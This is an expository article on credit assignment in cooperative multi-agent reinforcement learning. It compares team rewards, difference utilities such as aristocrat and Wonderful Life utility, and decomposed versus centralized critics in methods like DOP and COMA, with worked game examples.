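# Individual, team and partly shared objectives in cooperative multi-agent policy gradient

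## How cooperative agents learn from a team reward

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn by trial and error to act as a team. They all receive the same team reward, a single number that scores what they did together. Problems of this form include packet routing in networks, the coordination of self-driving vehicles, and many of the video games that researchers use as test beds. Each agent usually sees only part of the situation and must act without consulting the others.

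Policy gradient methods are one of the main ways to train a cooperative team. Each agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action it might take, and training shifts those probabilities in the direction estimated to raise the team's expected reward. Researchers disagree about whether to base each agent's shift on its own contribution, the value of what the whole team did, or the contributions of some teammates but not others. They also disagree, less openly, about how much this choice matters.

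### The task

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) uses the standard formal model, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It consists of a set of agents, a set of world states, a set of actions for each agent, and probabilities for how the state changes once all the agents have acted. At every step, the agents choose their actions simultaneously. The world then moves to a new state, each agent receives its own observation of it, and the team receives one reward, which depends on the state and the joint action, meaning the actions of all the agents together.

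In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) used small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each soldier or vehicle on one side and seeing only as far as it could fire. At each step, all the agents received the same reward, which was the damage the team inflicted minus half the damage it took, plus 10 points for each kill. A win added 200 points plus the team's remaining health. A simple hand-written strategy of running into range and then attacking the enemies one at a time won 98 percent of five-against-five battles with full sight, but 66 percent with the restricted view. An enemy out of range looks the same as a dead one, so an agent has to remember what it has seen.

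In a Dec-POMDP, each agent's policy depends on its local history $h_i$, the record of its own past observations and actions. A stochastic policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ after that history. Because no agent sees the others' choices before acting, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities.

This product form limits what a team can do. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2014; first appeared in 2000) illustrates the limit with a meal. One agent picks the drink and another the food, and the best diet is milk with cereal 90 percent of the time and vodka with pickles the other 10 percent. Agents who randomize separately in those proportions will serve vodka with cereal 9 percent of the time and milk with pickles another 9 percent. Even among policies of this form, the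 best one is very hard to find. Amato notes that solving a Dec-POMDP exactly takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case. Practical methods therefore improve the policies step by step and accept a local optimum, a point from which no small change helps.

### Returns, critics and central training

The agents learn to maximize their expected return. The return is the sum of rewards from the present step onward, $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 may shrink later rewards. If $h$ denotes the histories of all the agents and $a$ their joint action, then $Q(h,a)$ is the team's expected return if it takes $a$ now and follows its current policies afterwards. $V(h)$ is the average of $Q(h,a)$ over the joint actions those policies might produce. The advantage is $Q(h,a) - V(h)$, and a positive advantage means the joint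 action was better than the team's usual behavior in that situation.

In actor-critic methods, a second model, the critic, learns to estimate these quantities from experience, and the policy (the actor) learns from the critic's estimates. A centralized critic takes all the agents' actions as input, while an individual critic takes only one agent's action. In a task with a team reward, an individual critic still estimates the team's return, so "individual" describes only its input.

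Agents can train with a centralized critic because training mostly takes place in a simulator, where every observation and action is available. They no longer need the critic after training, and an agent acting alone could not use it anyway because it cannot observe all of the critic's inputs. This arrangement, called centralized training with decentralized execution, is the most common one in the field. Amato observes that nobody has formally defined it, and counts as centralized any information or coordination in training that the agents will lack when they act.

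### The policy gradient and its signal

Let $\theta_i$ stand for the adjustable parameters of agent $i$'s policy. The methods at issue all update them along a gradient of the form

$$g_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\; G_i\big].$$

The factor $\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely. The signal $G_i$ sets how far to move, and a negative signal reverses the direction. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the histories the team encounters and the joint actions it takes. The learner has only samples, so a single update can point well away from the average.

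Peshkin and colleagues proved that when $G_i$ is the team return, agents who each follow their own gradient make the same updates, step for step, as a single learner following the gradient of the team's return with respect to all the parameters. This holds because the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' action probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum in which only one term contains $\theta_i$. The result requires all the agents to learn at the same time from the same episodes, and it guarantees only a local optimum, which may be poor.

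So the formula stays put while the signal changes. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TAPE*, describe the stochastic methods in just this way, with an objective $G_i$ that differs from method to method, and Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the updates for individual and centralized critics side by side with only the critic exchanged. The main candidates are these, where $a_{-i}$ means the actions of everyone except agent $i$:

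| Signal $G_i$ | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sampled return | The reward the team went on to collect |
| $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, from an individual critic | Expected team return after agent $i$'s action, averaged over what its teammates may be seeing and doing |
| $Q(h, a)$, from a centralized critic | Expected team return after this exact joint action |
| $Q(h, a) - b(h, a_{-i})$ | The same, less a baseline; one choice of baseline gives aristocrat utility, the signal in Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA |
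| $k_i(h)\,Q_i(h, a_i)$, from a decomposed critic | Agent $i$'s own term in a team value written as a weighted sum |
| A sum of such individual measures over linked teammates | Coalition utility, a partly shared objective |

### Why a baseline leaves the expected gradient alone

A baseline is a quantity $b$ that the learner subtracts from the signal to reduce noise. It may depend on the histories and on what the teammates did. As long as it does not depend on agent $i$'s own action, it adds nothing to the expected gradient. Hold $h$ and $a_{-i}$ fixed and average over $a_i$ alone:

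$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\; b \;=\; b \sum_{a_i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

$$=\; b\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \;=\; b\, \nabla_{\theta_i} 1 \;=\; 0.$$

The first line uses the identity $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$, and the second uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. The result is zero for any histories and teammates' actions, so it is still zero after averaging over them. Foerster and colleagues prove this for their own baseline, and *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) states the result for any function of the state and the other agents' actions. The proof relies on the agents choosing their actions simultaneously. Given the histories, the teammates' actions then carry no information about $a_i$, so the average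 over $a_i$ is an average under $\pi_i$. The proof would fail for a baseline that varied with $a_i$, because it could not be moved in front of the sum.

A baseline changes the spread of the sampled updates but not their average. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, the team return is 102 after one and 100 after the other, and the parameter is the probability of the better action. Without a baseline, the sampled updates are $102/0.5 = 204$ and $-100/0.5 = -200$, which average 2. With a baseline of 101 subtracted from each return, both updates are exactly 2, so the noise is gone. In real tasks, a baseline does not remove all the noise.

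The lemma also implies that a method can leave a quantity out of an agent's signal without changing the expected gradient if that quantity does not vary with the agent's own action. Omitting a quantity that does vary with the action can change what the agent learns to do.

### Two meanings of "other agents' utilities"

The phrase "other agents' utilities" covers two things that fare very differently under this test.

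It can refer to the teammates' terms in a single team value that somebody has split up. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *DOP*, a method of decomposed policy gradients, build a centralized critic as a weighted sum,

$$Q_{tot}(h, a) = \sum_j k_j(h)\, Q_j(h, a_j) + b(h), \qquad k_j(h) \ge 0.$$

The only reward is still the team's. The critic learns the terms $Q_j$ by fitting their weighted sum to that reward, so $Q_j$ is not a reward that agent $j$ receives. The update for agent $i$ uses only $k_i Q_i$. The other terms, $k_j(h)\,Q_j(h, a_j)$, do not depend on $a_i$, so they act as baselines for agent $i$, and omitting them does not change the expected gradient computed with that critic. However, a weighted sum may not represent the team's value accurately.

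The phrase can also refer to separate rewards that teammates actually earn, when the designer wants their sum to be large. *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (Freed, Kapoor and colleagues, 2021) studies this setting. The correct learning signal for agent $i$ is the sum of all agents' expected future rewards, each of which may depend on what agent $i$ does now. In one of the paper's examples, one robot puts wheels on a conveyor belt, a second puts car bodies on it, and a third assembles the cars, each with a reward for its own job. The wheel robot can safely ignore the body robot's reward, since in normal operation neither affects how well the other does, but it must account for the assembler's reward because the assembler needs usable wheels.

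Training each agent only on its own reward removes all of these effects. Le and Ta (2026) point out in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* that this treats the gradient of every teammate's return with respect to the agent's policy as zero. Learning can be faster because it avoids the noise in the summed reward, which grows with team size, but the agents then cooperate only when doing so increases their own returns. Freed and colleagues propose leaving out only the rewards of teammates whose future rewards the agent's current action cannot affect. Their proof that this introduces no bias uses the same baseline lemma, since a reward that agent $i$ cannot influence can serve as its own baseline.

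*Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) acknowledges that the environment often supplies only one reward for the whole group, as in the StarCraft battles. In such a task, a teammate's "utility" has to be computed from the team's value.

Arguments about individual credit often confuse an agent's share of the team's value with a separate reward of its own. Lou and colleagues object that the objective in DOP "ignores other agents' utilities" and so limits cooperation, which suggests that each agent is selfish. But those utilities are the other agents' terms in a decomposed team value, and the agent's own term also comes from the team's reward. An agent trained this way may still cooperate badly, but not because it is indifferent to its teammates' rewards, since they have no separate rewards.

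### A game with two stable outcomes

Lou and colleagues also give a game small enough to work through by hand. Two agents, A and B, each choose $a_0$ or $a_1$ once, without seeing the other's choice, and the team receives a reward $R$ that depends on both choices. A's action comes first in the notation, so $R(a_0,a_1)$ is the reward when A takes $a_0$ and B takes $a_1$. The table gives all four rewards.

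| | B takes $a_0$ | B takes $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes $a_0$** | 2 | −4 |
| **A takes $a_1$** | −1 | 0 |

There are no histories and no later rewards, so the value of a joint action is its entry in the table. This value can't be written as a term for A's action plus a term for B's, because the table's two diagonals would then have equal sums, and they sum to 2 and −5. An action's value to the team therefore depends on what the other agent does.

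An outcome is a strict Nash equilibrium if the reward falls whenever either agent alone changes its behavior. The pair $(a_0,a_0)$ is one, since a change by A takes the reward from 2 to −1 and a change by B takes it to −4. The pair $(a_1,a_1)$ is another, since a change by A takes the reward from 0 to −4 and a change by B takes it to −1. The mismatched pairs are not equilibria, because either agent can raise the reward by switching. Peshkin and colleagues showed that strict Nash equilibria are local optima for gradient learning on a shared reward, so a team that learns this way may settle at $(a_0,a_0)$ or at $(a_1,a_1)$, where neither agent can raise the reward from 0 to 2 by acting alone.

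## The case for individual utilities

A team that learns from a shared reward may settle on a poor outcome, and a large team may take a very long time to settle at all. When a hundred agents learn at once, the reward each one receives depends mostly on what the other ninety-nine do, so it can easily drop after the agent makes a good choice. To reduce this problem, an individual utility should still measure what the agent did for the team but leave out as much as possible of what the others did.

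Wolpert and Tumer, at NASA's Ames Research Center, worked out the theory behind this proposal between 1999 and 2003. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they wanted to control large systems, such as communication networks and satellite constellations, with little or no central direction, by putting a separate learning program in charge of each part. They called the number each program tries to maximize its private utility, and asked which private utilities would lead to a high team reward. In their experiments, each program kept a running estimate of what each action earned. This is simpler than policy gradient, but later policy gradient methods adopted the same utilities.

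### Factored and learnable

An agent should not be able to gain by hurting the team. Write $R(a_i, a_{-i})$ for the team reward and $U_i(a_i, a_{-i})$ for agent $i$'s private utility. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system factored if

$$U_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge U_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \iff R(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge R(a_i', a_{-i})$$

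for every agent, every pair of its actions, and everything its teammates might do. (They state the condition for whole histories, but a single round of play is enough here.) As long as the teammates' actions stay the same, whatever raises the agent's utility also raises the team reward, and the reverse. The definition covers changes by one agent at a time and makes no promise about several agents changing together.

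Giving each agent a fair share of the team reward fails this test, as the El Farol bar problem, a puzzle about crowding, shows. In the version that Wolpert and colleagues used, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with $x$ visitors is worth $x e^{-x/6}$, which peaks at six visitors, and the team reward is the sum over the seven nights. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh, which is then worth almost nothing.

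Now suppose each agent receives an equal share of the worth of the night it attended. An agent on the ruined night gets practically nothing, but would get about 0.31 by moving to a night with six visitors. The agent gains a lot from the move, while the team loses a little because that night's worth falls from 2.21 to 2.18. Everyone on the ruined night has the same incentive, so attendance spreads out until all seven nights are overcrowded. In a typical run, the team reward after 2,000 weeks was 3.25, compared with a best possible reward of about 13.2. This happens even though the shares add up exactly to the team reward. Supporters of individual utilities therefore don't ask agents to pursue a share of the reward.

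Giving every agent the whole team reward is trivially factored. It does badly on the other requirement, learnability, which is a signal-to-noise ratio. In 2003, Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, used a measure that, slightly simplified, reads

$$\Lambda_i(U) = \frac{\big|\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a_i] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid a_i']\,\big|}{\sqrt{\sum_x f(x)\,\mathrm{Var}[U \mid x]}}.$$

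The numerator is the change in the agent's expected utility when it switches from one action to another. The denominator measures how much the teammates make the utility vary while the agent's own action stays fixed, averaged over the agent's actions with weights $f(x)$.

Suppose 100 agents each toss a coin to decide whether to add or subtract 1, and the team reward is the total. Switching one agent's choice changes the expected total by 2, while the other 99 agents' choices give it a standard deviation of about 10, so the learnability of the team reward is about 0.2. Learnability falls as the team grows. Tumer and Wolpert, in *A Survey of Collectives*, compare the problem to pay in a company. Stock options align an employee's interests with the firm's, but they work better in small firms than in large ones, where employees can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

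Tumer and Wolpert report a proof that an agent with a more learnable utility, suitably scaled, makes better choices on average, where a choice is better if fewer of the alternatives would have beaten it. In their 1999 introduction, Wolpert and Tumer present learnability as a guide for choosing between utilities. They note that it leaves out some of what makes learning hard, such as having very many variables.

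The two requirements are in tension. A utility that depended only on the agent's own action would be perfectly learnable, but in general it can't also be factored. In Lou and colleagues' two-agent game, A's better action depends on what B does, so any factored utility for A must depend on B's action, which adds noise to A's learning signal.

### Aristocrat utility

There is a large family of utilities that are factored and may still be much more learnable than the team reward. They have the form

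$$U_i(a) = R(a) - D(a_{-i}),$$

where $D$ can be any function of the teammates' actions. Tumer and Wolpert call these difference utilities. They are factored because $D$ is the same before and after agent $i$ changes its action, so the change in $U_i$ equals the change in $R$. For the same reason, $D$ is a baseline in the policy gradient sense.

It remains to choose $D$. If the teammates' actions do not depend on agent $i$'s, subtracting $D$ lowers the expected utility of all the agent's actions equally, so the numerator of the learnability ratio is the same for every $D$. The best $D$ is then the one that makes the denominator smallest. Let $\tilde R(x, a_{-i})$ be the team reward less its average over the teammates' actions when agent $i$ takes $x$, and let $\tilde D(a_{-i})$ be $D$ less its own average. The quantity to minimize is

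$$\sum_x f(x)\,\mathrm{Var}[R - D \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}} \sum_x f(x)\,\big(\tilde R(x, a_{-i}) - \tilde D(a_{-i})\big)^2.$$

The minimum can be found separately for each $a_{-i}$. The number with the smallest weighted squared distance from a set of values is their weighted mean, so the best $\tilde D(a_{-i})$ is $\sum_x f(x)\,\tilde R(x, a_{-i})$. Up to a constant that does not matter, this gives

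$$D(a_{-i}) = \sum_x f(x)\, R(x, a_{-i}).$$

If the weights are the agent's own action probabilities, the result is aristocrat utility, which is the team reward minus its average when agent $i$ redraws its action from these probabilities and the other agents' actions stay fixed. Tumer and Wolpert chose the name because the utility compares an agent's action with the average action. They call the approximations behind the result benign. The main one here is that teammates do not react to the agent during the period over which it learns.

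In the coin game, an agent's aristocrat utility is exactly its own contribution, 1 or −1, with no noise. It helps less when the value of an action depends on what others do. If A and B both choose at random in Lou and colleagues' game, $a_1$ is better for A by 0.5 on average. Aristocrat utility raises the learnability of that difference only from 0.23 to 0.29, because it removes the part of B's influence that is the same for both of A's actions but not the part that depends on how the two agents' actions combine.

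Aristocrat utility also has a practical drawback. Computing it requires the agent's action probabilities, which change once the agent starts to maximize it, so the utility no longer fits the agent's behavior. Wolpert and Tumer call this a self-consistency problem in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*. It does little harm in policy gradient, because the learner can recompute the average from the current policy at every update, and because any such average is a baseline and so doesn't change the expected gradient. COMA uses aristocrat utility in this way.

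### The Wonderful Life utility

For learners that estimate payoffs directly, Wolpert and Tumer preferred a utility that does not depend on the agent's probabilities:

$$W_i(a) = R(a_i, a_{-i}) - R(c_i, a_{-i}).$$

Here $c_i$ is a fixed default action. It often stands for doing nothing, in which case $W_i$ compares the team reward with what it would have been without agent $i$. $W_i$ is called the Wonderful Life utility, after the Frank Capra film about a man who sees what the world would be like if he had never existed, and is also known as the difference reward. Because $W_i$ is a difference utility, it is factored for any choice of $c_i$.

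Wolpert and colleagues do the calculation without a second simulation. They replace the agent's actions in the record of what happened and evaluate the reward formula on the altered record, even if events could never have unfolded that way. In the bar problem, an agent that went out on a night with $x$ visitors receives the night's worth with $x$ visitors minus the night's worth with $x-1$, so it needs to know only that night's attendance.

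The Wonderful Life utility is usually much more learnable than the team reward, but not always. The following values are for one agent when all agents choose at random.

| Signal | Learnability in the coin game | Learnability in Lou and colleagues' game |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Wonderful Life utility | Unlimited (no noise) | 0.20 |
| Aristocrat utility | Unlimited (no noise) | 0.29 |

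In Lou and colleagues' game, the Wonderful Life utility is noisier than the team reward whichever of A's actions is the default, because the default does very well with one of B's actions and badly with the other.

The choice of default matters in larger problems too. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer gave 60 agents a harder bar problem in which each had to attend a set number of nights a week, from one to six. Over 20 runs, the best default was the average action, a fictional agent that partly attends every night, and it did well for every number of nights. Doing nothing was a slightly worse default when agents had to attend many nights, and attending all seven nights was a poor default when they had to attend few. As the number of nights grew, performance fell much more with the team reward than with the do-nothing default. The average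 action works well because it approximates aristocrat utility, using the reward for an agent's average action in place of the average reward over its actions.

In the original bar problem with 168 agents, agents given the team reward also reached the best arrangement, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents given the Wonderful Life utility. In an easier version where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long. These times are averages over 50 runs. After 2,000 weeks of the harder version, a typical run had a reward of 13.05 with the Wonderful Life utility and 6.01 with the team reward. Unlike the equal shares, the team reward did not mislead the agents, but they learned much more slowly with it than with the Wonderful Life utility.

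### Choosing among imperfect devices

The best-known demonstration of aristocrat utility itself concerns faulty instruments. Tumer and Wolpert took a collection of devices that all measure the same quantity, each with its own fixed error, and looked for the subset whose average reading is most accurate. If $e_j$ is the error of device $j$, and $n_j$ is 1 if the device is in the subset and 0 if not, the team tries to minimize

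$$\frac{\big|\sum_j n_j e_j\big|}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

Each device has its own agent, which decides only whether to include it. A device with a large error may be useful if another errs by the same amount in the opposite direction, so a device's value depends on which others are included. Large collections have too many subsets to check them all.

The agents chose at random for the first 20 steps and then began learning, a few agents at a time. Each kept two estimates, one for including its device and one for leaving it out, and gave recent results more weight. Tumer and Wolpert ran this learner with the team reward, the Wonderful Life utility and aristocrat utility. They also ran a greedy search, which proposed a new subset at every step and kept it if it beat the best so far. With 100 devices, they drew 20 sets of errors and ran each 50 times, so every point on their curves averages 1,000 runs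 of 200 steps.

Agents with aristocrat utility found the most accurate subsets. Greedy search came next, and agents with the team reward had trouble learning at all. The gap between aristocrat utility and greedy search widened as the collection grew, reaching a factor of twenty at 1,000 devices. Even random choice improves with size, because a larger collection offers more ways to make errors cancel. Of the methods tested, including the Wonderful Life utility, only aristocrat utility improved faster than random choice.

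Two hundred steps is a very short run for a problem of this size. Simulated annealing, a standard search method that accepts some bad moves early on, did not have time to outperform greedy search. The experiment therefore measures how fast the agents improve, but does not show how good a subset each method would eventually find.

*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* (Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari) makes a similar comparison on a packing problem. Each of 20 agents chose a bin for one item, and the team tried to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with the Wonderful Life utility used 3.52 bins on average, while otherwise identical agents with the team reward used 7.84 and simulated annealing used 6.00.

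### A maximum along each axis

In a factored system, once every agent has found its best action given what the others are doing, no single agent can raise the team reward by changing its action. However, several agents might still raise it by changing their actions together. Tumer and Wolpert note this limitation when they introduce factoredness.

The outcome $(a_1,a_1)$ in Lou and colleagues' game is such a point. A perfectly factored and learnable system could stop there, just as a team trained on the shared reward could.

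Wolpert and Tumer treat this as a separate problem from the design of utilities. In their theory, a high team reward depends on how well agents maximize their private utilities, how closely those utilities agree with the team reward, and how good the outcomes are when no agent can improve alone. Aristocrat and Wonderful Life utilities address the first two, and they look to exploration for the third. Wolpert and colleagues tested the combination in the packing experiment. Adding the exploration step of simulated annealing to agents with the Wonderful Life utility raised the share of runs within one bin of the best result from 64 to 72 percent. Adding it to agents with the team reward changed nothing, and none of those runs came that close.

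### Learning the utility from experience

Aristocrat utility depends on the reward for actions the agent did not take. In the bar and device problems, the designer could calculate this directly from a formula for the team reward. StarCraft has no formula for how a battle would have gone if one soldier had stepped back, so a critic has to estimate the reward. A centralized critic has an enormous number of joint actions to learn about.

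DOP, the method of Wang and colleagues, makes this easier by restricting the critic to a weighted sum of one term per agent, $\sum_j k_j(h)\,Q_j(h,a_j) + b(h)$. Substituting this sum into the definition of aristocrat utility gives

$$U_i = Q_{tot}(h,a) - \sum_x \pi_i(x \mid h_i)\, Q_{tot}\big(h,(x,a_{-i})\big)$$

$$= k_i(h)\Big[\,Q_i(h,a_i) - \sum_x \pi_i(x \mid h_i)\,Q_i(h,x)\Big].$$

The teammates' terms and $b$ do not depend on $x$, so averaging over $x$ does not change them and they cancel in the subtraction. The result is agent $i$'s own term minus its average under the current policy, all multiplied by the agent's weight $k_i$. That average is a baseline, and dropping it leaves $k_i Q_i$, the signal in DOP's update.

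This signal does not contain the teammates' actions, so given the histories it is perfectly learnable, which a factored utility in general cannot be. Wang and colleagues avoid the conflict by assuming a team value in which the agents' contributions add up. Where the real contributions do not add up, the signal may no longer be factored.

The sum also reduces the computation needed to train the critic. Much of DOP's performance depends on off-policy learning, which means reusing old episodes. To do this, DOP has to average $Q_{tot}$ over all joint actions. With 10 agents and 20 actions each, an ordinary centralized critic would have to add up $20^{10}$ values, about ten trillion. The decomposed critic averages each agent's term separately, which takes only 200 values.

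### What an inaccurate critic can still get right

A weighted sum will often misjudge the value of a joint action. Wang and colleagues argue that policy gradient does not need those values to be right. What matters for agent $i$ is how good each of its actions is on average, given what its teammates currently do:

$$\bar Q_i(h,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid h_{-i})\,Q(h,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

They prove that a fully trained critic ranks each agent's actions in the same order as these averages. The proof treats training as a search for the weighted sum with the smallest squared error against the true values, where joint actions count in proportion to how often the team takes them. At the best fit, no small change to $Q_i(h,a_i)$ can reduce the error. This means that the errors average to zero over the teammates' actions, for each of agent $i$'s actions separately:

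$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid h_{-i})\,\big[\,Q(h,a) - Q_{tot}(h,a)\,\big] = 0.$$

The critic's average for each action therefore equals the true average. In a weighted sum, that average is $k_i Q_i(h,a_i)$ plus a quantity that is the same for all of agent $i$'s actions. So if $k_i$ is not zero, $Q_i$ ranks the actions correctly. $k_i Q_i$ also gives the exact differences between their averages.

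Lou and colleagues' game is a severe test because no sum can fit its rewards. If both agents choose at random, the best-fitting sum gives these values, with the true rewards in brackets.

| | B takes $a_0$ | B takes $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes $a_0$** | 0.25 (2) | −2.25 (−4) |
| **A takes $a_1$** | 0.75 (−1) | −1.75 (0) |

Every entry is wrong by 1.75, and the joint action the critic rates highest actually earns −1. Yet the row and column averages are correct. On average, $a_1$ is better than $a_0$ by 0.5 for A, and $a_0$ is better than $a_1$ by 2.5 for B, as in the true table. The signal is not factored with respect to the true reward, because it rates $a_1$ higher for A even when B takes $a_0$. But it is right on average under B's current policy. Once B learns to take $a_0$ more than four times in seven, $a_0$ has the higher true average for A, and a critic that keeps up with the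 policies will also rate it higher.

Wang and colleagues build their policy improvement theorem on this result. Suppose an update changes the probability of each action by a small amount $\delta\,\beta_i(a_i)$, and gives larger changes to actions with higher $Q_i$. For small $\delta$, the team's value in a given situation changes by approximately

$$\delta \sum_i \sum_{a_i} \beta_i(a_i)\,\bar Q_i(h,a_i).$$

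An agent's probabilities always sum to 1, so its changes $\beta_i$ sum to zero. The changes are also in the same order as the averages $\bar Q_i$, so probability moves from worse actions to better ones and the sum of the products $\beta_i \bar Q_i$ cannot be negative. Applying this argument at each step of an episode proves the theorem that the update does not lower the team's expected return.

The theorem assumes idealized conditions. Policies and critics are tabular, with a separate adjustable number for every situation and action, the critic has finished fitting the true values, and updates are very small. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks can break the rule linking larger changes to higher $Q_i$, and that DOP's critic learns from its own earlier estimates rather than true values. They expect improvement as long as the rule holds in most cases. The proof also assumes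 that the change in an agent's probabilities can depend on every agent's history, although the agent's policy can respond only to its own. The proof therefore fits best when all agents observe the same things. Even then, it guarantees steady improvement only toward a local optimum, which is no stronger than the guarantee for a shared reward.

The weighted sum has further support when actions are continuous, such as a force or a direction. A smooth function is nearly linear over a small region, and a linear approximation to the team's value is a sum of one term per agent. Wang and colleagues show that if the slope of the value changes at a bounded rate, the error of the best weighted sum shrinks with the square of the distance from the agents' current actions.

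### Centralized-decentralized mismatch

Wang and colleagues also argue that the usual centralized critic harms learning, through a problem they call centralized-decentralized mismatch. Each agent chooses its action from its own history, but its update uses a value that depends on everyone's actions, including those of teammates who are exploring or have learned badly. Suppose agent $i$ takes its part in the best joint action, but the value of doing so, averaged over what its teammates currently do, is negative. The update then makes agent $i$ less likely to take that action again. Because agent $i$ now plays worse, the centralized critic assigns lower values to its teammates' good actions, and their policies get worse too.

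Their formal statement is that, with agent $i$'s action fixed, the variance of its update is proportional to the variance of $Q_{tot}$ over its teammates' actions. The definition therefore covers two different faults, a noisy signal and a low average. A decomposed critic removes the noise because $k_i Q_i$ does not vary with the teammates' actions. Wang and colleagues calculate that in a team of $n$ agents this cuts the variance of the update to roughly $1/n$ of its value when the whole $Q_{tot}$ is the signal. The calculation assumes that the agents' terms are independent and equally variable, which they concede is a strong assumption. It also compares DOP with a signal that has no baseline, so it does not measure DOP's advantage over COMA.

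The experiments on DOP date from 2020 and cover methods of that time. Each result is an average over 12 random seeds, with a 95 percent confidence interval. The simplest test was a one-step game for three agents with 14 actions each. The team earned 10 if the agents took actions 1, 5 and 9 respectively, and lost 10 for any of the other 2,743 combinations. Over 10,000 steps, DOP outperformed COMA and MADDPG, another method with a centralized critic. DOP's estimates of the joint values had extra error, as expected from a weighted sum, but its updates varied much less.

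This game suits DOP well. If the teammates choose at random, the first agent's correct action is worth −9.90 on average and each of its other actions is worth −10, a tiny difference compared with the noise. The game therefore tests whether an agent can detect a weak signal, but not whether it can learn the correct action when the average favors a wrong one.

On StarCraft battles, the full version of DOP beat COMA and two leading value-based methods, VDN and QMIX, by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues believed it was the first multi-agent policy gradient method to clearly beat value-based methods on that benchmark. Much of the lead came from reusing old episodes, because On-Policy DOP, a version restricted to fresh data, did much worse. On-Policy DOP is the more informative comparison with COMA because Wang and colleagues describe the decomposed critic as the only difference between the two,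 and it still did better. On one map, COMA's policies came close to the best performance but got worse after 2 million steps, while On-Policy DOP's performance remained stable.

They attribute the difference to mismatch, reasoning that COMA's critic can represent everything DOP's can and more. But a critic that can represent more is also harder to train on limited data. COMA may have done worse because its estimates were poor, not because even accurate estimates would depend on teammates' actions. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, since replacing the critic changed both how hard it was to train and how its estimates depended on teammates' actions.

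The Aggregation task is closer to the feedback loop in the definition. Five agents have to reach the same landmark. The team earns 10 when all five are there and loses 10 if they don't manage this within 25 steps, so the four that arrive are penalised if the fifth doesn't. Wang and colleagues compared the version of DOP for continuous actions with MADDPG and MAAC, which both have undecomposed critics. MADDPG and MAAC found successful arrangements but quickly lost them, while DOP learned to succeed and remained stable.

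In another task, ten agents push a millstone and win if they make it spin fast enough clockwise. Their forces add up, so a weighted sum is a natural way to describe the team's value. DOP gradually learned to give clockwise pushes much higher values than counterclockwise ones, even though the agents received only a team reward. It also outperformed the earlier methods.

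## The case for training every agent on the team's value

The best-known policy gradient methods with centralized training compute each agent's signal from the whole team's actions. They are based on the premise that an action's value in a cooperative task often depends on what teammates do at the same moment, and that a critic cannot represent this dependence unless it receives those actions as input. DOP instead gives each agent a signal that contains no information about its teammates' actions.

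### Learning with individual critics

The simplest way to apply policy gradient to a team is to let each agent learn from its own experience, with its own policy and an individual critic. Foerster and colleagues call this independent actor-critic and built two versions to compare with COMA. In the first, the critic estimates the value of the agent's history, and the agent updates its policy using the temporal-difference error, $r_t + \gamma V(h_i') - V(h_i)$, where $h_i'$ is the agent's next history. This error measures how much better the step turned out than the critic predicted. In the second, the critic estimates $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$, and the agent updates its policy using that value minus its average under the policy. In both versions, all the agents shared one set of network parameters and received the team reward.

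Foerster and colleagues argued that without shared information in training, agents have difficulty learning strategies that depend on how they interact, and each agent has difficulty estimating what its own actions contributed to the team's reward. Lou and colleagues' two-agent game illustrates both problems. If B chooses at random, A's critic learns average values of −1 for $a_0$ and −0.5 for $a_1$. The average for $a_0$ hides the reward of 2 that the team receives when both agents take it. When B's choice leads to a reward of −4, A's critic has no input that could explain it. A's estimates also become outdated as B learns, even though A's own observations have not changed.

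### How COMA computes credit

The simplest centralized critic estimates a single team value and gives every agent the same temporal-difference error. Foerster and colleagues objected that this shared error does not distinguish one agent's contribution from another's and becomes very noisy when many teammates are exploring.

COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, instead trains a centralized critic to estimate $Q(h,a)$, the team's return after a joint action. For each agent, it holds the teammates' actions fixed, looks up the critic's value for every action the agent could have taken, and averages these values using the agent's current probabilities. The signal is the value of the actual joint action minus this average:

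$$A_i(h,a) = Q(h,a) - \sum_x \pi_i(x \mid h_i)\, Q\big(h,(x,a_{-i})\big).$$

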